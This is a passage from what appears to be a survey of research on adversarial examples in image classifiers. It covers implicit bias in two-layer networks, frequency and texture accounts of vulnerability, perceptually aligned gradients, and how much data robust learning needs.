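|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, with a negative bias that keeps it off for other inputs | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One unit per input, no bias | 111 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The network with the smallest parameters is the least robust. Its parameters can be so small because it uses a single unit for all the inputs in a class. That unit's weight vector is proportional to the average of those inputs, so tiny shifts along each of them add up.

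Lyu and Li had suggested that longer training might improve robustness, because it increases the margin relative to the size of the parameters, and they saw noticeable improvements in their experiments. The example is compatible with this, because a growing margin can make a network more robust than it was and still lead it to a solution far less robust than the best one.

### Nearly perpendicular training inputs

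Vardi and colleagues proved two theorems about m training inputs of length √d, where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The first is that if p ≤ c·d for some constant c < 1, there is a two-layer ReLU network with m units that classifies every training input correctly and withstands any perturbation of length up to (1 − c)√d/4. The first row of the table shows this network's design.

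The second theorem requires m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and a fixed minimum share of inputs in each class. Every two-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions then changes its prediction on every training input when an attacker adds or subtracts the vector

z = η·(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m),

for some η > 0. The length of z is of order √(d/m). If the inputs are almost perpendicular, m can be proportional to d, and z then has a constant length although the inputs have length √d.

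The proof relies on the form that the KKT conditions give to each unit's weights,

wⱼ = vⱼ·Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ, summed over the training inputs,

where vⱼ is the unit's output weight, λᵢ ≥ 0, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is active on xᵢ and 0 if it isn't. Take an input with label +1, on which the output is exactly 1. Subtracting z doesn't raise the input to any unit with a positive output weight, but it does raise the input to those with a negative one. Some of these may be off at first. Part of z switches them on, and the rest increases their combined effect by at least 2, so the output falls to −1 or below.

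The theorem holds for any number of units and any starting weights. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a smooth fit to noisy data requires many parameters, but here training leads to a fragile solution however many parameters the network has. Since z depends only on the training set, one perturbation works on every training input and on every such network. This would explain both universal perturbations and transfer between networks trained on the same data.

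The theorem covers only training inputs, and only when their number doesn't exceed the input dimension d. In simulations, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the inputs had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single small vector flipped the predictions for all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were also random, so the networks had only memorised their data and there was no pattern to predict on new inputs.

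### Clusters and averaging

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to networks that do predict well. The inputs form k Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, the training set almost certainly includes examples from every cluster. Every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however many units it has.

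A robust network with one unit per cluster also exists, and it withstands perturbations up to √d/8. But if each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes the trained network misclassify nearly all inputs. Different clusters are about √d apart, so with k = 100 clusters the perturbation is about a tenth of that distance, ignoring constants.

A linear classifier shows where the factor √k comes from. Suppose its weights are (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d, where the μs are the cluster centres and the ys are their labels, +1 or −1. An input from one cluster has a large inner product only with its own centre, so the output is about +1 or −1. But all k centres contribute to the weight vector, which gives it length √(k/d). An attacker therefore needs to move the input only about √(d/k) to change its predicted class.

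Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks are sensitive in the same way. The KKT conditions imply that units with positive output weights have large components along all the positive clusters, and the same holds for units with negative output weights and the negative clusters. In the robust network, only one unit responds near any given input, but keeping the other units off requires larger parameters.

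The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, so it also fools networks trained on different samples from the same clusters. This could explain why two MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of the data were fooled by some of the same adversarial examples.

This setting illustrates the last of the four possibilities listed by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, that people are using the wrong algorithm. When the clusters are tight, the much older nearest-neighbor method, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, resists perturbations of order √d.

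The theorem's conditions are strict. For d = 3,072, they allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. They also imply that a flat boundary separates the classes almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether a change to the network could avoid the problem. In their version, K clusters have exactly perpendicular centres of length 1. They compared two classifiers:

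F(x) = ReLU(sum of μₖ·x over positive clusters) − ReLU(sum of μₖ·x over negative clusters)

F_p(x) = sum of ReLU(μₖ·x)^p over positive clusters − sum of ReLU(μₖ·x)^p over negative clusters.

Both are accurate when the clusters are tight, but F fails at perturbations of length about 1/√K, while F_p, for p of at least 2, withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or 0.71. With 50 clusters in each class, an attacker can move a positive centre by 0.1 towards each negative one, a total distance of 0.71. This lowers the output of F from 1 to −4 but that of F₃ only to 0.95, because F₃ cubes each 0.1 to 0.001.

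To steer training towards F_p, Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a function they call pReLU, defined as ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1). For inputs of length 1, this equals the ReLU's output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w, so a unit responds weakly to inputs that aren't closely aligned with w.

The change matters most early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the units first rotate and later grow. Each unit with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the positive examples that activate it, minus the negative ones. With the ReLU, all of these examples count equally, so the unit turns towards the class average. When p is at least 3, examples at a small angle to the unit count for more, so it tends to turn towards a single cluster. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the ReLU units learned only the two class averages, while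 the units with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres and their network was much more robust.

Min and Vidal only conjectured that training reaches these two solutions in general. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, have since proved that gradient descent leads to averaging in two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. They also report that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half of the conjecture. They showed that on data from such clusters, gradient flow on a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the best possible ℓ2 robustness, without adversarial examples. The fragile outcome therefore depends on the activation function as well as on gradient training.

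Evidence from real images is more limited. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to distinguish odd MNIST digits from even ones, so that each digit was a hidden cluster. Robustness rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the units did not learn individual digits, so something other than the proposed mechanism must explain the gain in robustness. Robustness also improved when the networks were trained to identify the digit, a task without hidden clusters.

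### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. One piece is enough if one class has positive values of the feature and the other has negative values, while classes that occupy five alternating intervals require four.

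One dataset from Shah and colleagues has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One coordinate needs a single linear piece to separate the classes, and the other 49 need four. A boundary that used all 50 would lie further from the data than one that used only the simple coordinate. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced this measure to 0.5, no better than chance. Shuffling the other 49 left it at 1.0, so the network had ignored them.

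Likewise, networks trained on images that stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck, used only the digit. The bias appeared across network designs and variants of gradient descent, and neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed it. It persisted even when noise limited the simple coordinate to 95% accuracy while the complex ones still allowed 100%.

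A network trained on the clustered data responds to every cluster direction at once, whereas here it responds to one feature out of many. Both networks still end up with a nearly flat boundary, even though a more complicated one would be further from the data. An attack on the simple feature would also transfer to every network that relies on it.

Simplicity bias causes vulnerability only when the simplest feature is easy to alter. Turning a zero into a one takes a large, visible change, so a network that uses only the digit might resist small perturbations better than one that also uses the vehicle. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early evidence for the bias came from partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously and establish the bias for networks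 with one hidden layer.

### Optimizers and adversarial training

The training algorithm can matter as much as the activation function. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two points, x with label +1 and −x with label −1, where x has one entry of 1 and 300 entries of 0.1. Gradient descent from zero produces weights proportional to x. These weights give the largest possible ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which is 2, but a change of 0.13 per entry reverses the prediction. An algorithm that only ever adjusts the weight with the steepest gradient puts all the weight on the first entry. The ℓ2 distance then falls to 1, but the classifier withstands any change below 1 per entry. The threat model therefore determines which algorithm gives the more robust classifier.

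Adversarial training doesn't remove this dependence. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial training of a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks. In this setting, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin under attack among weights with the same ℓ2 norm.

If training in the example allows changes of 0.05 per entry, the resulting classifier withstands changes of only 0.15. If training allows changes of 0.1 or more, the classifier stops using the weak entries and withstands changes of 1. The algorithm's bias toward weights with a small ℓ2 norm therefore still affects robustness, particularly when training uses small perturbations. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) examines how such biases affect robustness on new data.

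### Deep networks and natural images

Lyu and Li's result covers networks of any depth, but the proofs that KKT points are fragile cover only two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open question. The KKT conditions also describe the limit of training, which takes extremely long to approach. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ in their simulations. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, its margin relative to parameter size was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. A faster schedule made this margin several times larger in the same number of passes, so ordinary training probably stops far from the limit.

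Averaging over clusters also seems too weak to explain the fragility of image classifiers by itself. Paiton and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network failed on about half of the test images after a change of length 0.1. If each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25, two typical images are about 20 apart, or 200 times that length. In Min and Vidal's model with K clusters, the centres are √2 apart and the averaging classifier fails after a change of length 1/√K, so the ratio is √(2K). A ratio of 200 would require 20,000 perpendicular clusters, but CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space can contain at most 3,072. Either the effect builds up over many layers, which the two-layer theorems don't cover, or other causes account for most of the vulnerability.

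## Frequencies, textures and perceptually aligned gradients

Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. They didn't show what those patterns look like. One proposal is that they consist of very fine detail. A related proposal is that networks recognise objects by surface texture, whereas people use shape. Both suggest that a network that relies less on fine detail or texture should be harder to attack.

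### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a set of evenly spaced light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges. On a grid 32 pixels wide, the highest frequency along a row is 16 cycles per image, where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark.

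If every wave pattern has length 1, the squared ℓ2 length of an image is the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, so an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can use any mix of frequencies. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies and vary much less in the high ones. By Goh's formula, an attack does more damage to linear features that vary less over the data, so a predictive pattern made of high-frequency waves is easy to reverse as well as hard to see.

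### The case for high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at a chosen cutoff. They show eight test images, split at 12 cycles, for which a network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. To people, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

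Suppose removing an image's high frequencies changes a network's prediction. If the network classified the original correctly, the filtered image is an adversarial example whenever the perturbation budget ε exceeds the norm of the removed part. But that norm may be much larger than the budgets used in benchmarks, so this argument alone doesn't explain why tiny perturbations change predictions.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) give stronger evidence that high frequencies are useful. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs containing only the highest frequencies. The remaining detail was nearly invisible until they rescaled it, yet accuracy exceeded 50%. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, so that the images looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

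Wang and colleagues also tried to make networks less sensitive to high frequencies by smoothing the filters in a trained network's first layer, mixing each weight with its neighbours. Under projected gradient descent attacks with an ℓ∞ size of about 8/255, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while an adversarially trained network reached 40.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarially trained networks had smoother filters than standard ones, but smoothing the filters reproduced only a small part of their robustness.

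### Attacks at other frequencies

The high-frequency account inspired defences that compress or blur an image before classifying it. Yin and colleagues explain why these defences fail. They added one wave at a time, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who knows that the defence removes fine detail can therefore look for coarser patterns that cause errors.

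They also measured the frequencies of perturbations found by projected gradient descent. Perturbations for a standard network had roughly equal strength at all frequencies, which is a much larger share of high frequencies than photographs have. Perturbations for an adversarially trained network had mostly low frequencies, much like photographs. Adversarial training had made the network less sensitive to fine detail. It raised accuracy on images with speckle noise from 70% to 82%, but lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog, a mostly low-frequency change, from 90% to 73%.

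Most of the early evidence on frequency came from CIFAR-10. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, using a close relative of the Fourier transform that splits an image into 64 frequencies. Standard CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to the perturbation's high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity towards low frequencies. On the other two datasets, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for a second network design and for ℓ2 attacks. It also held for shrunken images, so image size doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

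The datasets also differ in how much networks need low frequencies to classify images. When Maiya and colleagues hid 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They also found that low-frequency perturbations can be imperceptible on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, so a perturbation has to be faint to be invisible, but it doesn't have to be fine-grained.

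Maiya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result shows that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend partly on the training method, so their conclusion that these frequencies simply depend on the dataset is a little too strong. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations for a network biased towards low frequencies are also concentrated at low frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive vary with the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Attacks exploit whatever information the network uses, which on some datasets includes a lot of fine detail.

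### Texture and shape

The texture account comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional network). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

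Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the training data, not the network's design. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to most distortions, including several kinds of noise, although none of them appeared in its training data. Training a network on both the original and the repainted photographs lowered its error score on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3.

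Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test exaggerated the difference between people and networks. The "texture" in the images often included colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues also shows only which one determines the answer when they conflict, and doesn't measure how much a network relies on either in an ordinary photograph.

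They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges, and suppressed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local parts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

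| Observer | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The basic network depended far more on local shape than on texture, and modern training reduced that dependence considerably. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they separate the cues imperfectly, because smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling adds artificial edges. They also mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so results on harder images could differ.

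These results don't show that reducing texture bias protects a network against worst-case perturbations. The distortions that Geirhos and colleagues used don't depend on the network, whereas an attacker searches for the direction in which a particular network is weakest. Shape bias may not explain robustness even to ordinary distortions. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on repainted images can help whether or not the network becomes more shape-biased.

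CLIP gives another reason for doubt. Its profile in the table is almost human, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a CLIP model matches to a caption fill nearly as many dimensions as those a standard network assigns to a class. A network can use the same broad cues as people on natural photographs and still respond to inputs that look nothing like those photographs. Relying on shape instead of texture doesn't make a network more robust if it detects shape through faint differences that an attacker can alter.

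### The band that people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need. They showed 14 people and 76 networks grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs with noise added in one frequency band at a time. Each band spanned one octave, a doubling of frequency. For each band, they recorded the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise is enough to do this, the observer must rely on that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results.

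People relied on a band of spatial frequencies about one octave wide, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, or 4 to 8 pixels per cycle in the 224-pixel images. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide and extended both above and below the human one, so noise that barely affected people could make networks fail.

Adversarial training made the networks more robust but widened their frequency band even further beyond the human one. Across adversarially trained networks, the band's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in robustness. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust.

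In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea. They started from networks trained to classify ImageNet while matching recordings of human brain activity. These networks were more robust than ordinary ones, especially when the recordings came from later stages of the visual system. The gain disappeared when the recordings were paired with the wrong images, so it depended on what the brain activity represented.

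Shao and colleagues used the frequencies of successful perturbations as a measure of what each network relied on. Networks were more robust when a larger share of the perturbation's energy was in the human band, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical orderings). The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the share in the highest octave.

These correlations made the frequency explanation look very strong, but it failed when the researchers tested it by changing the training images. They replaced 30% or 50% of the images with versions that preserved the structure in a chosen frequency band and scrambled it in the others. Steering networks towards the human band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Steering them towards low frequencies helped modestly, although it changed the networks' frequency use much more than matching them to brain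 recordings had. So the shift in frequencies seems to be mostly a side effect of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

### What adversarially trained networks respond to

The input gradient of a class score measures how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Displayed as a picture, the gradient of a standard network looks like static, while that of an adversarially trained network often highlights recognisable parts of the object. Researchers call such a gradient perceptually aligned. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Tsipras and colleagues were the first to notice this effect.

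The difference is easier to see after following the gradient for many steps. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe how changing an image to raise a class score usually gives a grainy version of the original in a standard network, while in an adversarially trained network it gives an image that resembles the class. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, so aligned gradients are not unique to adversarial training.

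The internal activations change too. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report that the representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, meaning that one can roughly recover an image from its activations, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust dataset. This fails with a standard network, because tiny changes to any starting image are enough to produce the required activations.

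Robustness alone doesn't guarantee either property. A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust, but its gradient is zero and its activations may contain no information about the input. The properties appear when a network has to resist perturbations and still tell the classes apart.

Yin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes the gradients look meaningful by biasing them towards low frequencies, as some techniques for visualising networks do deliberately. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gradients of standard ImageNet networks don't resemble the class, even though these networks are already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, according to Maiya and colleagues.

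*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv et al., 2023) showed that small image perturbations computed from adversarially trained networks, but not from standard ones, also affect people, strongly and precisely changing which category they see. The "wormholes" are short routes through image space from one perceived category to another. It remains open whether every image has such a route nearby, or whether routes lead to every category. Because the networks are imperfect models of human vision, a search guided by them may miss some routes, so the measured effects are lower bounds on how much small changes can alter what people see.

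### Which causes which?

Since adversarial training produces aligned gradients, alignment could be a by-product of robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether alignment also produces robustness by adding a training objective that rewards aligned gradients. The resulting networks were significantly more robust across several datasets and architectures, and robustness increased with better alignment. The objective also improved existing forms of adversarial training.

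This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the gradient's appearance itself protects the network. An objective that controls the gradient's direction may also make the gradient smaller or more stable, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size predicts vulnerability to very small perturbations almost perfectly.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes that both properties come from off-manifold robustness, which means the network's output barely changes when an input moves away from the data manifold. To see how this could work, suppose a linear classifier on a flat manifold has a gradient with a component of length 1 along the manifold and a component of length 5 perpendicular to it. The gradient's length is √26, or about 5.1, and only 4% of its squared length lies along the manifold, so it looks mostly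 like static when displayed as an image. With a margin of 5, a perturbation of length 0.98 reaches the decision boundary.

Removing the off-manifold part doesn't change the output on any natural image. But the gradient now points along the manifold, where changes resemble differences between real images, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length 5. The off-manifold part makes the classifier easy to attack, so adversarial training can remove it. It also looks like noise, so an objective for aligned gradients can remove it too. This would explain why the link between robustness and aligned gradients works in both directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* earlier offered a similar conjecture in terms of tilted boundaries.

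The explanation also implies that more robustness isn't always better for alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* distinguishes three levels of robustness that affect alignment and accuracy differently: weak, excessive, and a level in between that matches the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of each class given the image. In the linear example, once the off-manifold part is gone, pushing for more robustness can only shrink the part that separates the classes.

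### Is vulnerability a mismatch with human vision?

The claim that neural networks and people use different features must be true in one sense. A perturbation counts as adversarial because it changes the network's answer but would not change the answer of the people who supply the labels. The claim explains adversarial examples only if it specifies which features differ and predicts what happens when a network is trained to use the features people use.

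On that test, the versions based on frequency and texture do badly. Shao and colleagues gave networks a human-like frequency bias, but this didn't make them more robust. Adversarial training does improve robustness, yet it moves networks' frequency band further from the human one. The brain-matched networks became more robust by learning from human brain activity, which supports a broader version. But networks biased towards particular frequencies showed little or no increase in similarity to human brain representations. Nobody has yet explained what the brain-matched networks acquired in terms of a simple property of images.

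The results on gradients support the claim that networks that resist small perturbations while still classifying well tend to respond to changes people can recognise, but they don't establish that such networks see as people do. Under attack, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still fails on about 26% of images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people fail on roughly 10%.

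## How much data robust learning needs

A network might rely on fragile patterns because it has seen too few examples to learn the right ones, which is the second of the four possibilities that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed. Theoretical results seem to conflict on whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. It needs many times more examples in one simple model, but two proofs from 2026 show that, in the general theory of learning, it needs at most a constant factor more.

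### A gap in the Gaussian model

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The d-dimensional vector θ has Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, while σ grows as d^(1/4). The learner doesn't know θ.

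A simple learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n training examples and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the matching entry of θ plus a random error of size σ/√n. On a new input, the score in favour of the correct label averages about d and varies by about σ‖w‖, which is about σ²√d when n = 1. If σ² is a small enough fraction of √d, this variation is well below d, so one example is enough for high clean accuracy.

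An attacker who can change each entry by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the number of training examples n is small, the weights are mostly random error, with an average absolute size of about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εdσ/√n. To keep this below d, the learner needs more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples, a number that grows as √d because σ² does.

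Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. After one training example, about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is still right on about 98% of new inputs, because the slight majority of correct signs adds up over 3,072 entries and the random errors in the weights mostly cancel. Under attack it is right on only about 1%, because an attacker can exploit all of those errors at once. After 25 examples, its accuracy under attack is over 99.9%.

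Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learner can do much better. Suppose θ has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector μ with entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). Given the training data, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian centred on μ, and new negative inputs follow one with the same spread centred on −μ. The attacker subtracts μ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

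This attack stays within the limit if no entry of μ exceeds ε. The largest of d Gaussian entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so the attack works whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. With d, σ and ε as in the example and a single training input, about 1% of the entries of μ exceed the limit. If the attacker caps those entries at 0.5, the classes still overlap so much that no classifier can be right on more than about 54% of inputs.

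The attacker computes μ from the training data alone, so the same perturbation works against every model trained on that data. Two models trained on separate small samples would share few errors, so the theory predicts much weaker transfer between them. This fits the MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, in which perturbations transferred far better between networks that shared training images.

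Unlike the results on concentration of measure, the theorem allows a robust classifier to exist. A classifier with θ as its weights would be almost perfectly robust. The lower bound is an average over possible values of θ, so prior information about θ could reduce the number of examples needed. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into networks might help.

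### A task on which rounding removes the gap

In their second model, each input entry is +1 or −1 and equals the matching entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ shrinks as d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for high clean accuracy, but linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to withstand perturbations comparable in size to τ. No linear classifier withstands perturbations much larger than 3τ.

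A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids the problem by first rounding every entry to +1 or −1. A change of less than 1 can't alter an entry's sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One training example then gives high robust accuracy for any ε below 1. The two models need similar amounts of data for clean accuracy but very different amounts for robustness.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them should help there too. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

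On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on test images without an attack (clean accuracy) was about 87%. The network could therefore fit the training images robustly, but its robustness did not generalise well to new images. In tests with training sets of different sizes, robust accuracy also took more images to level off than clean accuracy did.

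### Images without labels

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. The learner fits a first classifier to the few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then averages yᵢxᵢ over the newly labelled examples, using the guessed labels as yᵢ. In the example above, the first classifier is right about 98% of the time. Its mistakes shrink the contribution of θ to the average by only about 4%, while the random errors in the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

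They proved that this method, called self-training, needs only a constant factor more inputs than learning with true labels. If only a share α of the unlabelled data belongs to the task, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant examples as it would if all the data did.

They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. Their method builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its perturbed version. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, which helps explain why unlabelled images are useful. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured at ε = 8/255.

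| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |

These robust accuracies come from attacks older than AutoAttack, so they aren't directly comparable with RobustBench results. In the last row, extra data without adversarial training did not improve robustness. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, 531,000 extra unlabeled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Using their true labels added at most one more point.

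### Overfitting and generated images

Adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, in which further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while performance on attacked test images gets worse. Rice and colleagues reported this effect in 2020, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) describe it in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. More training images should make this overfitting less likely, because the network can't just fit the peculiarities of a small set.

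Researchers soon began to generate the extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues credit Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that large synthetic datasets improve adversarial training, and report that later work used up to 50 million images. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that better image quality also helped, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The usual measure of quality is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match perfectly.

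### Scaling laws and their ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict how adversarial training improves with scale. For perfect synthetic images, one of them is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms vanish as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. For imperfect images, B and E also depend on FID, so even an unlimited supply of poor images leaves a higher loss.

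One scaling study trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from several image generators. According to its scaling formulas, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good. Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same amount of computation. A larger training run then produced the network that now leads RobustBench.

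This formula predicts the ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier, assuming perfect images and unlimited computation. Matching the estimated human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, at least several hundred million times the computation used for the paper's best network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain and applies only to one family of networks and one training method. A better algorithm could have a different E or improve faster.

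The estimate that people would also score about 90% rests on the judgments of only three people, all members of the research team. They and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images on which the network failed under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

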